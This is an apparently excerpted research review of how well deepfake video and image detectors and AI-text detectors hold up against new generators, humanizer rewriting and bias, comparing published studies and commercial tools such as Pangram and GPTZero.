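A detector trained on samples from an image or video generator usually does very well on more of that generator's output, so the output clearly has flaws that can be detected. Few researchers deny that detectors lose accuracy when a new generator comes out without the same flaws, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss is due to the new generator and whether retraining can restore accuracy soon enough to matter.

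### What detectors learn

A face-swap program generates a face and pastes it into a real frame. The skin tone may shift slightly where the new face meets the old head, and the program may have to stretch the face to fit. Early detectors looked for these blending edges and distortions, or for people who didn't blink naturally. Looking for blending edges doesn't help against a model that generates the whole frame, because it pastes nothing in.

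Generators that create a whole image leave traces in its fine detail. Many compute a small or compressed version of the picture and then expand it to full size. The expansion applies the same calculation throughout, which can leave a faint, regular texture. A detector can find this texture by measuring the picture's frequencies. Gradual changes, such as a darkening sky, are low frequencies, and changes from one pixel to the next are high ones. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* that generative adversarial networks typically leave a grid-like pattern. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, often don't.

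BitMind's image detector may depend on a single step of this kind. Miyachi and Uys tested it on 21 image generators, and its AUROC was at least 0.999 on 18 of them. It did worst, at 0.856, on Hourglass, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and so has no compressed version to expand. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of the expansion, but they aren't sure, because it did well on a few other generators that lack that step.

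Video offers a further clue, since a face or background object may change unnaturally between frames. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a detector built to measure how much this clue adds. One network examined single frames, and another tracked how their features changed over time. The first network alone sorted videos into real ones and three kinds of fake with 91.1% accuracy. Adding the second raised this to 94.1%, so most of the evidence was in the single frames.

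Richings and colleagues also examined a version of the detector trained with only the labels "real" and "fake". It still grouped the fakes by kind, with face swaps, altered mouths and animated photographs in different clusters. The detector had apparently learned what each kind of fake looks like, which would explain why a new kind can get past it.

Other detectors compare the picture with the sound, for instance by checking whether the lips match the words. Richings and colleagues expect this to become less useful as generators get better at synchronising the two. Their own detector ignores sound, and the other recent video studies discussed below also tested silent clips, so none of these studies shows how well detectors catch cloned voices.

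### From a contest to fakes found online

Detectors were already less accurate on unfamiliar videos in 2020, when Facebook ran a contest called the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The best entry on the public test videos was right about 83% of the time, but the winner was right only about 65% of the time on videos that the entrants had never seen.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains images, audio recordings and videos that circulated online in 2024. BitMind's video detector missed about three in four fakes on this dataset at a strict threshold. According to Miyachi and Uys, the AUROC of open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic test sets. For a detector that had scored nearly 1, a drop of that size leaves an AUROC close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

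The best commercial detectors scored 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video, compared with 0.56 and 0.63 for the best open-source detectors. Training on part of the collection raised the best open-source video detector's score to 0.82, but no open-source image detector scored above 0.73 even with such training. Miyachi and Uys also cite audits of commercial tools that found a similar gap on real political deepfakes.

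These results show that academic tests overstated the detectors' accuracy, but they don't show why. Fakes found online come from newer generators than academic ones, but people have also compressed, cropped and edited them, and the genuine clips tested alongside them are more varied. To measure how new generators affect accuracy, researchers have to change the generator and keep as much else as possible the same.

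### The Alan Turing Institute's test

Richings and colleagues came closer to this with DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos of people talking. The first version came out in August 2024 and the second in April 2025. Each contains more than ten thousand videos of about 200 people. The second version features different people, and its fakes were made with almost entirely different software. The researchers trained one detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions, always on people who hadn't appeared in the training videos.

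| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The older detector went from missing about one fake in eighty to missing more than one in three. Retraining it on the newer version fully restored its accuracy, so the newer fakes were no harder to detect once the detector had trained on similar ones.

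Richings and colleagues attribute the fall to about six months of progress in deepfakes, but some of it probably has another cause. Just over half the fakes in the newer version are "avatars", which software animates from one still photograph, and the older version has none. The newer version also includes face swaps made with SimSwap, a program from 2020, while some of the older version's fakes come from a 2022 program. The fakes in the newer version were all new to the detector, but they were not all made with recent programs.

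The bottom row of the table suggests another cause. The newer detector flagged 24% of the older version's real videos, an error that changes in generators can't explain. The two sets of real footage must differ in some way that affects detectors, such as lighting or cameras, and that difference may also have contributed to the older detector's losses.

The study also measured how much new material a detector needs. With videos of about 100 people, training a new detector from a network that had learned to recognise everyday objects worked better than updating the old one. With far fewer people, updating worked better. Old training could also make a detector worse. When both had half the new training data, the updated detector scored 61.7% on avatars and the new one 81.2%, on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

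### Seven new video generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DF26*. They collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking, in settings such as a press conference or a studio interview, and had a language model describe each one. Seven video generators, released between July 2025 and March 2026, then produced 2,420 fakes from the descriptions. Some of the fakes also started from the real clip's first frame. All the clips were five seconds long and had the same resolution.

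Nine published detectors did badly, and the best had an AUROC of 0.697 on the whole collection. Another fell from 0.943 on a 2025 collection of altered faces to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Some did much worse than guessing on particular generators. One had an AUROC of 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real videos. Reversing its scores would give 0.864, but nobody would know to do that without labelled samples from the new generator.

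All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real footage in which software altered the faces. The result is therefore strong evidence against using a detector with seven-year-old training data on a kind of fake it wasn't designed to detect, but much weaker evidence about detectors whose makers keep them up to date.

Shykula and colleagues checked this by retraining one of the better detectors on a very small sample, the 71 real clips of official statements and the matching fakes from HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open-source generator. They then tested it on the other settings. For the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on, the results were:

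| Generator | AUROC with 2019 training data | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.968 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.699 |

Samples from one recent generator were enough to make the detector good at recognising three others. This is some of the best evidence that detectors can keep up, but the benefit can be uneven. Kling's fakes were no easier to detect than before, and when the researchers retrained the detector on samples from a different generator, LTX 2.3, its average score fell below that of the version with 2019 data. Nobody could have known in advance which generator's samples would help most. Part of the gain may also come from the researchers preparing the training and test clips in the same way.

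### Old or merely unfamiliar?

If unfamiliarity is what matters, a generator's release date should add little information once we know how well the detector handles that generator. Biswas (2026) tested a version of this idea in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, with a detector trained on face swaps and 21 generators from 2016 to 2024.

| Kind of fake | Generators | Release years | AUROC |
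|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 6 | 2016–2023 | 0.815 to 0.948 |
| Real face with altered expression or speech | 6 | 2019–2023 | 0.427 to 0.822 |
| Wholly generated face | 9 | 2020–2024 | 0.433 to 0.766 |

The detector did better on a face swap from 2023 than on an altered mouth from 2019. But Biswas treats the six face-swap programs as familiar to the detector, so the table shows that a detector's training data matters, not that training on one year's face swaps prepares it for the next year's.

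Biswas mainly studies calibration, or how well a detector's percentages match reality. If a detector is well calibrated, nine in ten of the items it scores at 90% are fake. Biswas had expected calibration to worsen with each new generation of fakes. Calibration errors did tend to be larger for newer generators, with a correlation of 0.30 between release date and error, but the correlation fell to 0.01 once Biswas accounted for the detector's AUROC on each generator.

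This result does not show that detectors keep up, because the analysis holds AUROC constant, and a falling AUROC is most of the drift that people worry about. AUROC was somewhat lower for newer generators, with a correlation of −0.30. Biswas also tested a more realistic setting, in which the detector carried over a correction fitted to familiar fakes. Even with AUROC held constant, error in that setting had a correlation of 0.36 with release date. With only 21 generators, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so a moderate effect of age is still possible.

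With the carried-over correction, the average gap between the detector's percentages and reality was about 3 points on generators it handled well, and 45 points on those where it was close to guessing. A score like the 96.9% that Hive gave Netanyahu's café video can therefore mean very little if the video is unlike those the detector handles well. Biswas found that untrustworthy percentages can be spotted without labels, by measuring how uncertain the detector's scores are across a batch from one source. This measure separated the 14 generators with untrustworthy percentages from the other seven almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. About 100 labelled frames from a new generator were then enough to correct the percentages. The correction doesn't make a poor detector useful, because a calibrated detector that can't tell real from fake will give everything a score near the base rate.

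### Keeping a detector current

Fontana and colleagues simulated years of updates by feeding small detectors six collections of fakes in order of release date, from 2018 to 2024. Across more than 600 runs, they compared eight ways of updating a detector without retraining it from scratch. Updating was up to 155 times faster than full retraining and could preserve most of what the detector had learned. In one of the better runs, the updated detector finished with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.871 for full retraining.

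On collections the detectors hadn't yet been trained on, the average was about 0.5. Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique imprint, so learning to recognise one doesn't help with the next. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the subject of the images changed as well as the generator, from faces in the earlier collections to general images in the last two. Those two also share a generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

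Some detectors do recognise output from generators they were not trained on. Shykula and colleagues trained a detector on one generator, and it also recognised output from three others. In the BitMind study, even the oldest version of each detector did much better than chance on generators that were not in its training data. Some of the traces that generators leave evidently carry over from one to another, though nobody can yet predict which.

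A detector that covers more generators is more likely to find a familiar trace in the output of a new one. BitMind's image detector averages the scores of four networks trained in different ways. Each network fails badly on some kind of fake. For example, one had an AUROC of 0.211 on the face swaps from FaceForensics++, while two others scored about 0.95. The averaged score had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on all 31 kinds of fake that Miyachi and Uys tested.

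They also froze their detectors in April 2026 and tested them on fakes that contestants made more than two months later. The image detector caught 92% and the video detector 80%, with little change over the three weeks of the test. The test stream contained no real images or videos, so the test could not measure the false positive rate. At the same threshold, the video detector had flagged about 14% of the real clips in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Some of the later fakes may also have come from generators in the detectors' training data.

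Whether a detector keeps up then depends on how quickly people take up new generators. Let $u$ be the share of fakes in circulation that come from generators the detector hasn't trained on. Its overall recall is

$$(1-u)\,r_{\text{familiar}} + u\,r_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

The older Turing detector catches 98.7% of fakes from familiar generators and 64.2% of fakes from unfamiliar ones. Its overall recall is therefore about 95% if one fake in ten comes from an unfamiliar generator, and 81% if half do. A platform that retrains every month could keep that share low and hardly notice any drift. But for someone whose likeness appears in a fake from a generator released last week, the lower figure applies.

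### People and detectors notice different things

Shykula and colleagues also showed muted clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, down from 74.5% and 69.8% on two older collections. They called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so their balanced accuracy was about 64%, which is clearly better than guessing but still far too low to rely on. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% result as barely above chance, but that description doesn't account for how rarely the volunteers mislabelled real clips.

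In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) showed 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists 22 clips that had been more heavily processed. The viewers recognised 44.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the real clips, a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The specialists did no better than the students. With so few clips, a different selection might have changed the result considerably.

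In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied fake footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Most of the generators started from the first frame of a real clip, as someone might start from a genuine news photograph. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. All five reviewers mistook the same 633 fakes for real footage.

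Liang and colleagues conclude that videos that mislead people are also difficult for detectors, but their results give little evidence about whether fooling people makes a clip harder to detect. Seven conventional detectors averaged an AUROC of only 0.475 on the 633 clips that misled people. The same detectors averaged between 0.439 and 0.573 on each generator's full set of clips, so they were failing almost everywhere.

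But in DF26, when the generator LTX 2.3 started from a real first frame, volunteers called its fakes fake only 25.2% of the time, about as often as they did with real clips. Three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips, among their better results. By contrast, people recognised 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, while most of the detectors rated them as more authentic than real video. So a detector may still catch a fake that viewers can't tell from real video, and a newsroom can gain from using both an experienced viewer and a detector.

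### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark can mislead even when its fakes are recent. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos and reported how many fakes each one caught when its threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate. None caught more than 15%. The two strongest detectors changed places depending on the measure:

| Detector | What it looks for | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
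|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Changes in motion between frames | 0.693 | 1.3% |
| WaveRep | Traces in fine detail | 0.638 | 14.1% |

To be caught at a 1% false positive rate, a fake has to score higher than 99% of real clips. D3 gives fakes somewhat higher scores on average but rarely scores them that high, so at this threshold it does no better than flagging clips at random. WaveRep's scores barely separate most fakes from real clips, but a few fakes score high enough to be caught. A platform that wants to avoid false accusations should prefer WaveRep, even though D3 has the higher AUROC.

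Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of new generators from that of reposting. Social media platforms compress every upload, mainly by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice. WaveRep's AUROC fell only from 0.98 on an earlier benchmark to 0.93 on the new fakes before compression, but after five rounds of simulated reposting it was close to guessing. Skyra-RL, a detector built on a model that reads both video and text, was affected more by the new generators than by compression. Its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on the new videos, and compression lowered it by only another 0.06.

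WaveRep would fail in the same way on a fake from an old generator, so its collapse isn't drift. The collapse also depends on where someone uses the detector. A platform that checks a clip at its first upload may still find traces that are gone by the time a fact-checker receives the clip through several messaging apps.

The real videos in a benchmark matter as much as the fakes, because a benchmark of tidy, well-lit clips would not reveal two weaknesses in detectors. D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine footage with ordinary camera faults, such as unsteady autofocus or grain in poor light, than on other real footage. The blurred background of Netanyahu's video may have caused a similar mistake. Detectors built on language models missed more fakes that showed war, crime or disasters than fakes of other subjects, possibly because genuine footage of such events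 is also chaotic and of poor quality.

Some detectors score well by learning incidental features of the test material. Miyachi and Uys mention that differences in compression and resolution revealed the correct labels in a large collection of AI images. Liang and colleagues found that Skyra, which receives 16 frames of a video with the time of each one, relied on the final time. In its published training data, a final time of exactly five seconds went with one of the two labels. When Liang and colleagues had one generator make clips of about five seconds instead of varying their length, the share of fakes that one version of Skyra caught rose from 34% to 96%.

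They then replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Skyra's average balanced accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, so much of its apparent skill had come from the times. If the next generator makes eight-second clips by default, a detector like this will seem to suffer from drift, although the pictures may be no harder to recognise.

### A test that would settle it

None of these studies isolates drift, but together they suggest how to. An independent tester would freeze a detector and its threshold on a given date. Some months later, the tester would collect three groups of clips on the same subjects and compress them all the same way: newly made fakes from generators that existed before the date, fakes from generators released after it, and real footage filmed in the same period. If the detector caught 90% of the fakes from older generators and 60% of those from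 newer ones, the 30-point difference would be drift, because reposting, subject matter and processing would affect both groups equally.

The test would need many real clips. DF26 has 271, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag fewer than three, and one more or one fewer would noticeably change the result. With 3,000, as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a true rate of 1% would usually produce a measured rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. The test should also include the commercial detectors that platforms and newsrooms use, since most of the recent results come from research software that nobody has updated.

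Alongside the frozen detector, the tester would run a version that its maker keeps retraining, and record how many days after each generator's release it takes to catch that generator's fakes as reliably as older ones. For a platform's purposes, detectors are keeping up if this takes a week and few people use a generator in its first week, but not if it takes six months, even if they eventually score well.

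The retrained version would also show whether fakes are losing the differences that detectors rely on. In the Turing study, retraining brought recall back to 99%, so the newer fakes still differed clearly from real video. If the best score after retraining fell with each new generator, the fakes would be getting closer to real footage, and faster updates would no longer solve the problem. Richings and colleagues accept this may happen and think watermarks and records of origin would then be the only recourse.

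## Do text detectors hold up when writers adapt?

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on undisguised AI text, but many people try to disguise it. *DAMAGE*, a 2025 paper by Masrour, Emi and Spero of the detector company Pangram Labs, reports that two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's GPT Store were "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. A detector's maker can respond by retraining on rewritten text. The dispute is over how much accuracy this restores and whether it leads to more false accusations against honest writers.

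### Predictable words and labelled examples

One kind of detector measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text from left to right and estimates, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, a text of $T$ words has a perplexity of

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing between roughly three equally likely words each time. If the last word instead had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be about 6.3. AI text tends to have low perplexity because generators favour likely words. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the surprise varies across the text. Perplexity-based detectors don't need examples of AI writing, but they tend to misclassify human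 writing that uses common words and stock phrases as AI text.

The other kind is a classifier, a network that learns from texts labelled "human" or "AI". Masrour and colleagues describe how they trained Pangram's. They started with human writing from before 2022 and had language models write a counterpart to each document on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier couldn't separate the two groups by length alone. After the first round of training, they ran the classifier over a large collection of human writing. They added the texts it wrongly flagged to the training data, each with an AI counterpart, and trained it again. This method, called hard-negative mining, concentrates the training on the human writing that looks most like AI writing.

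Outsiders can't always tell how a commercial detector works. The research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls it a trained classifier and cites the company's own paper.

Predictable wording used to be a good sign that AI had written a text. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) report an AUROC of about 0.91 for perplexity on answers from ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, two fairly old generators. Trained classifiers scored at least 0.994 when the training and test texts came from the same collection, but all of them did worse on a different collection. On newer text, predictability can be misleading. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages of official American prose in an exaggerated AI style. Two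 predictability detectors had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the rewrites as more human than the originals. This may be partly because official prose is itself quite predictable.

### Near-zero errors on undisguised text

The strongest results for text detectors come from Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news stories, blog posts, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With every detector's threshold at 0.5, the error rates were:

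| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa, an open detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open detector missed very little only because it flagged almost everything. Pangram and GPTZero are far better than OpenAI's withdrawn classifier.

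Tuning the threshold separately for each genre improved Pangram's results further. It then missed at most 2% of any generator's passages in any genre, and flagged at most 0.75% of human-written passages. But the best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to nearly 1 for novels. A school could tune a detector this way only if it had labelled samples of both human and AI work for each kind of assignment.

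A policy cap, which fixes the false positive rate in advance, is more practical because setting it requires only human texts. At a cap of 0.01%, the strictest that Jabarian and Imas tried, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most generators. GPTZero and Originality.ai did badly at that cap but much better at a cap of 1%.

The strictest cap, 0.01%, is less precise than it sounds. One false accusation in a sample of 1,992 is already a rate of 0.05%, so a detector can meet the cap only by making none. Finding none in that sample is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 150 false accusations in every 100,000 essays. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

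The researchers then ran the AI passages through a commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones, and GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. GPTZero had been almost as good as Pangram on undisguised text, so testing detectors on such text gives little idea of which will still work when writers adapt.

### When a model imitates an author

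Epoch AI tested the same three companies' detectors as they stood in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. They came from 99 published authors, five passages each, and were divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author. For one, the model read samples of the author's work and imitated their style. For the other, it got only a short instruction on the same topic, such as to write a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages.

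| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: scientific papers | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

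The similarity of scientists' writing can't fully explain the scientific result, because the detectors caught nearly all of the plain scientific passages. GPTZero missed one, and the others missed none. Those passages may have been less like real papers because they came from a short instruction. The imitated writers were also all well known, and the models may have been trained on much of their work, so imitations of ordinary people might be easier to catch.

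Imitation makes a detector's all-clear less reliable but hardly affects how far its flags can be trusted. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the papers that a journal receives, all of them imitations that Pangram misses 25% of the time. A paper that Pangram clears would still have about a 2.7% chance of being AI-written, compared with close to zero if the AI text were plain. A flag would remain strong evidence, because imitation doesn't change how often Pangram wrongly flags human-written papers. Pangram had no false positives in 495 passages, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages. Even at 0.6%, about 93% of the journal's flags would be correct.

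Originality.ai's false positives show that an error rate measured in one test may not hold in another. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of its 19 false positives were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. In the Chicago test, it had flagged only 0.1% of human passages, half of which came from novels. But it had also missed up to 37% of AI text in that test, while it missed almost no plain AI text in Epoch AI's. The version that Epoch AI used seems to flag text more readily, as if it had a lower threshold. A school that relied on the Chicago figure would have badly underestimated the risk of wrongly flagging its creative-writing pupils' work.

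### What the detectors have learned to recognise

Developers turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant by training it further. Xu and colleagues tested whether commercial detectors treat the two alike. They gave both versions of Llama 3 8B the first sentence of 256 human passages, let them continue, and had the detectors score only the continuation. These are the average probabilities that the detectors gave to a human author:

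| Detector | Base model | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

Another model, Qwen3 8B, showed similar gaps, and so did both models when the first sentence came from an AI text.

The detectors seem to recognise habits that a model acquires when developers turn it into an assistant. If they recognised machine writing in general, they should have caught both versions, since a machine wrote all of these continuations. Xu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and add that the surrounding text also matters, since continuations of human sentences looked slightly more human.

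This fits both the convergence argument and the best reply to it, which is that companies mostly sell assistants. But base-model text may still be detectable. Masrour and colleagues left base models out of Pangram's training data because the models' output was noticeably worse and few people used it, so Pangram may never have learned what such text looks like. Earlier detectors did well on text from Grover and GPT-2, which had no assistant training either.

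The obvious experiment is to train a current detector on plenty of text from current base models. If the detector then caught base-model text, the gap in the table would be due to missing training data, which a company could add in its next update. If it didn't, detectors would depend on quirks that developers add to models in later training and might one day remove. Xu and colleagues leave open whether this later training has to leave a detectable trace at all.

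The finding changes little for teachers for now, because pupils mostly use assistants, and base models are bad at following an instruction to write an essay on a set topic. But "AI detector" is a somewhat misleading name for a tool that recognises the style of particular products.

### Evasion and retraining

Research detectors can fail almost completely when someone trains a rewriter to evade them. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used such a rewriter to cut the average recall of four research detectors to 2.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Xu and colleagues found that the same rewriter had little effect on GPTZero or Pangram, so the *StealthRL* result doesn't predict how commercial detectors will perform.

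Retraining a detector can restore its ability to catch rewritten text but make it less accurate on unaltered text. Gu, Li and Hu (2026) report in *MASH* that a retrained detector caught at least 88% of rewritten texts in each of six subject areas. Its accuracy on unaltered text didn't change for news but fell in the other five areas, dropping from 99.7% to 30.6% on essays. The retraining set had 1,000 human texts and 1,000 rewritten ones but apparently no unaltered AI text, so the detector may have lost its ability to recognize such text. A better mix of training texts might have avoided much of the loss.

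*One pager brief on Pangram Labs* reports that retraining raised the company's detection of humanized text from 73% to 94%, and that its detector still caught 100% of ordinary AI text. Humanized text made up less than 1% of the training data, though the company repeated it many times. When Masrour and colleagues trained on the output of every humanizer they had, the classifier wrongly flagged human writing significantly more often, but this false positive rate stayed low when they used only the tools that wrote most fluently. They also put human writing through the same tools and labelled the result "human", so that the classifier wouldn't treat rewriting itself as proof of AI authorship.

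Those figures come from the company, but the Chicago test is consistent with them. However, Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* reports that Pangram passed 86% of 588 adversarial AI samples as human. The auditor had found a weakness and built the samples to exploit it, so 86% is not the miss rate for a typical cheat. The auditor was fairly impressed by how solid Pangram was under attack, but one determined person was still able to find a weakness that the company's own testing had not removed.

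#### When rewriting backfires

Baidya and colleagues found that light paraphrasing by a small language model made AI text easier to detect. This is probably because the paraphrasing model adds its own traces to the text.

Whether paraphrasing makes AI text easier to detect depends on the measure. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine research detectors on paraphrased AI text. AUROC rose for five of them, but all nine caught fewer AI texts when the threshold was set to allow a 1% false positive rate on unaltered human writing. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of AI texts it caught at that threshold fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing had made the AI texts' scores more alike, so fewer were low enough to pass for human in an average comparison, which raised AUROC, but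 fewer were also high enough to clear a strict threshold.

Humanizers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial ones and found that each had changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only examples or terms, so rewording them didn't always make the text false. Counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still altered at least one in at least a fifth of the documents. A teacher who checks the dates and quotations in a suspicious essay may therefore find something a detector missed, although people also make these mistakes without AI.

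The same study also tried a very simple checker, which was to ask a general-purpose model called Jev who had produced each text. Jev gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. On official prose that had been through a humanizer, its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four dedicated research detectors. However, at a threshold of 0.5, it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. With a higher threshold that allowed only 5% false positives, it caught 57% of the humanized texts. That is good for a model with no special training, but much too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone.

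#### Training on altered text from the start

A detector's maker can prepare for evasion before it becomes common. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 1.5 million texts, many of which had been deliberately altered. The detector also cleans up each new text before scoring it. On the hidden part of a public benchmark with twelve kinds of alteration, it caught 96.6% of AI-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

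Cleaning the training texts as well as the texts being checked removed the alterations that the detector needed to learn from, and turned about 35% of one collection's examples into duplicates. Cleaning helped against only two of the twelve kinds of alteration, but it raised recall on those to 97%, from 11% for one and 1% for the other.

The benchmark sets a separate threshold for each subject area, using human texts from that area. Mady and colleagues argue that real users rarely have the labelled texts to do this, so they also fixed one threshold in advance and used it on two other collections. Average balanced accuracy on those collections was 93.1%, which is respectable, though less impressive than the benchmark result, and probably closer to what a user would get. Almost all of their AI text came from generators current in 2023, so it is still unclear how well the detector works on newer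 models.

### Who gets falsely accused

Worries about bias go back to a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity. When the researchers simplified the word choices in the American essays, detectors flagged more of those too, so a limited vocabulary was evidently enough to get human writing flagged as AI-generated.

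Those detectors are now more than three years old. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test on 135,389 mostly academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each paired with a version that a professional editor had corrected. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which scores how predictable a text is, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

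The collection contained no text known to be AI-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had a perfect score. Binoculars had a rate of 0.0%, but when Wang and colleagues tried its official threshold on their own development data, it flagged almost no AI text either. A rate of 100% likewise suggests a threshold that doesn't suit academic prose, rather than a bias against non-native writers. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they couldn't measure whether non-native writers fare worse, but they did show that an open detector with its default settings is unsafe to use on this kind of writing.

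Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, looked into reports that autistic people face more false accusations of using AI. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. The GPT-2 detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the others. The gap was slightly wider (1.7% against 1.2%) when they cut every post to 300 words. This is weak evidence about the tools that schools use now, because the detector is old and forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic.

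In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. Teachers may have made many of these accusations without a detector, or before consulting one, so a better detector might not have prevented them.

Short texts are a more consistent problem. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human documents, then cut the documents to 50 words. RADAR, a trained classifier, then flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only about 1%, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. In the Chicago test, Pangram did much better on passages of under 50 words, flagging at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers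 only in texts of under 300 words, which is below the minimum length it recommends.

Honest writers can also trigger a detector through changes they can't see. Most robustness tests alter only the AI texts, although human writing also passes through grammar checkers and formatting tools. Shill and Nandi altered both. One invisible change led a predictability detector to flag 98% of human documents, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. This change would have looked like an improvement in a standard test, because altering only the AI texts raised the detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996. When both the human and AI texts were altered, the AUROC was 0.576. Cleaning the text first brought the false positive rate back to 1%, so schools can reasonably ask whether their detectors do this.

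The main gap in the evidence on the best commercial detectors is how well they work on writing by particular groups of people. Masrour and colleagues included many essays by learners of English in their evaluation of Pangram, but neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reports separate error rates for non-native writers. The test material also included work by published authors and old product reviews, which are not much like a 15-year-old's homework.

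### Testing over several rounds

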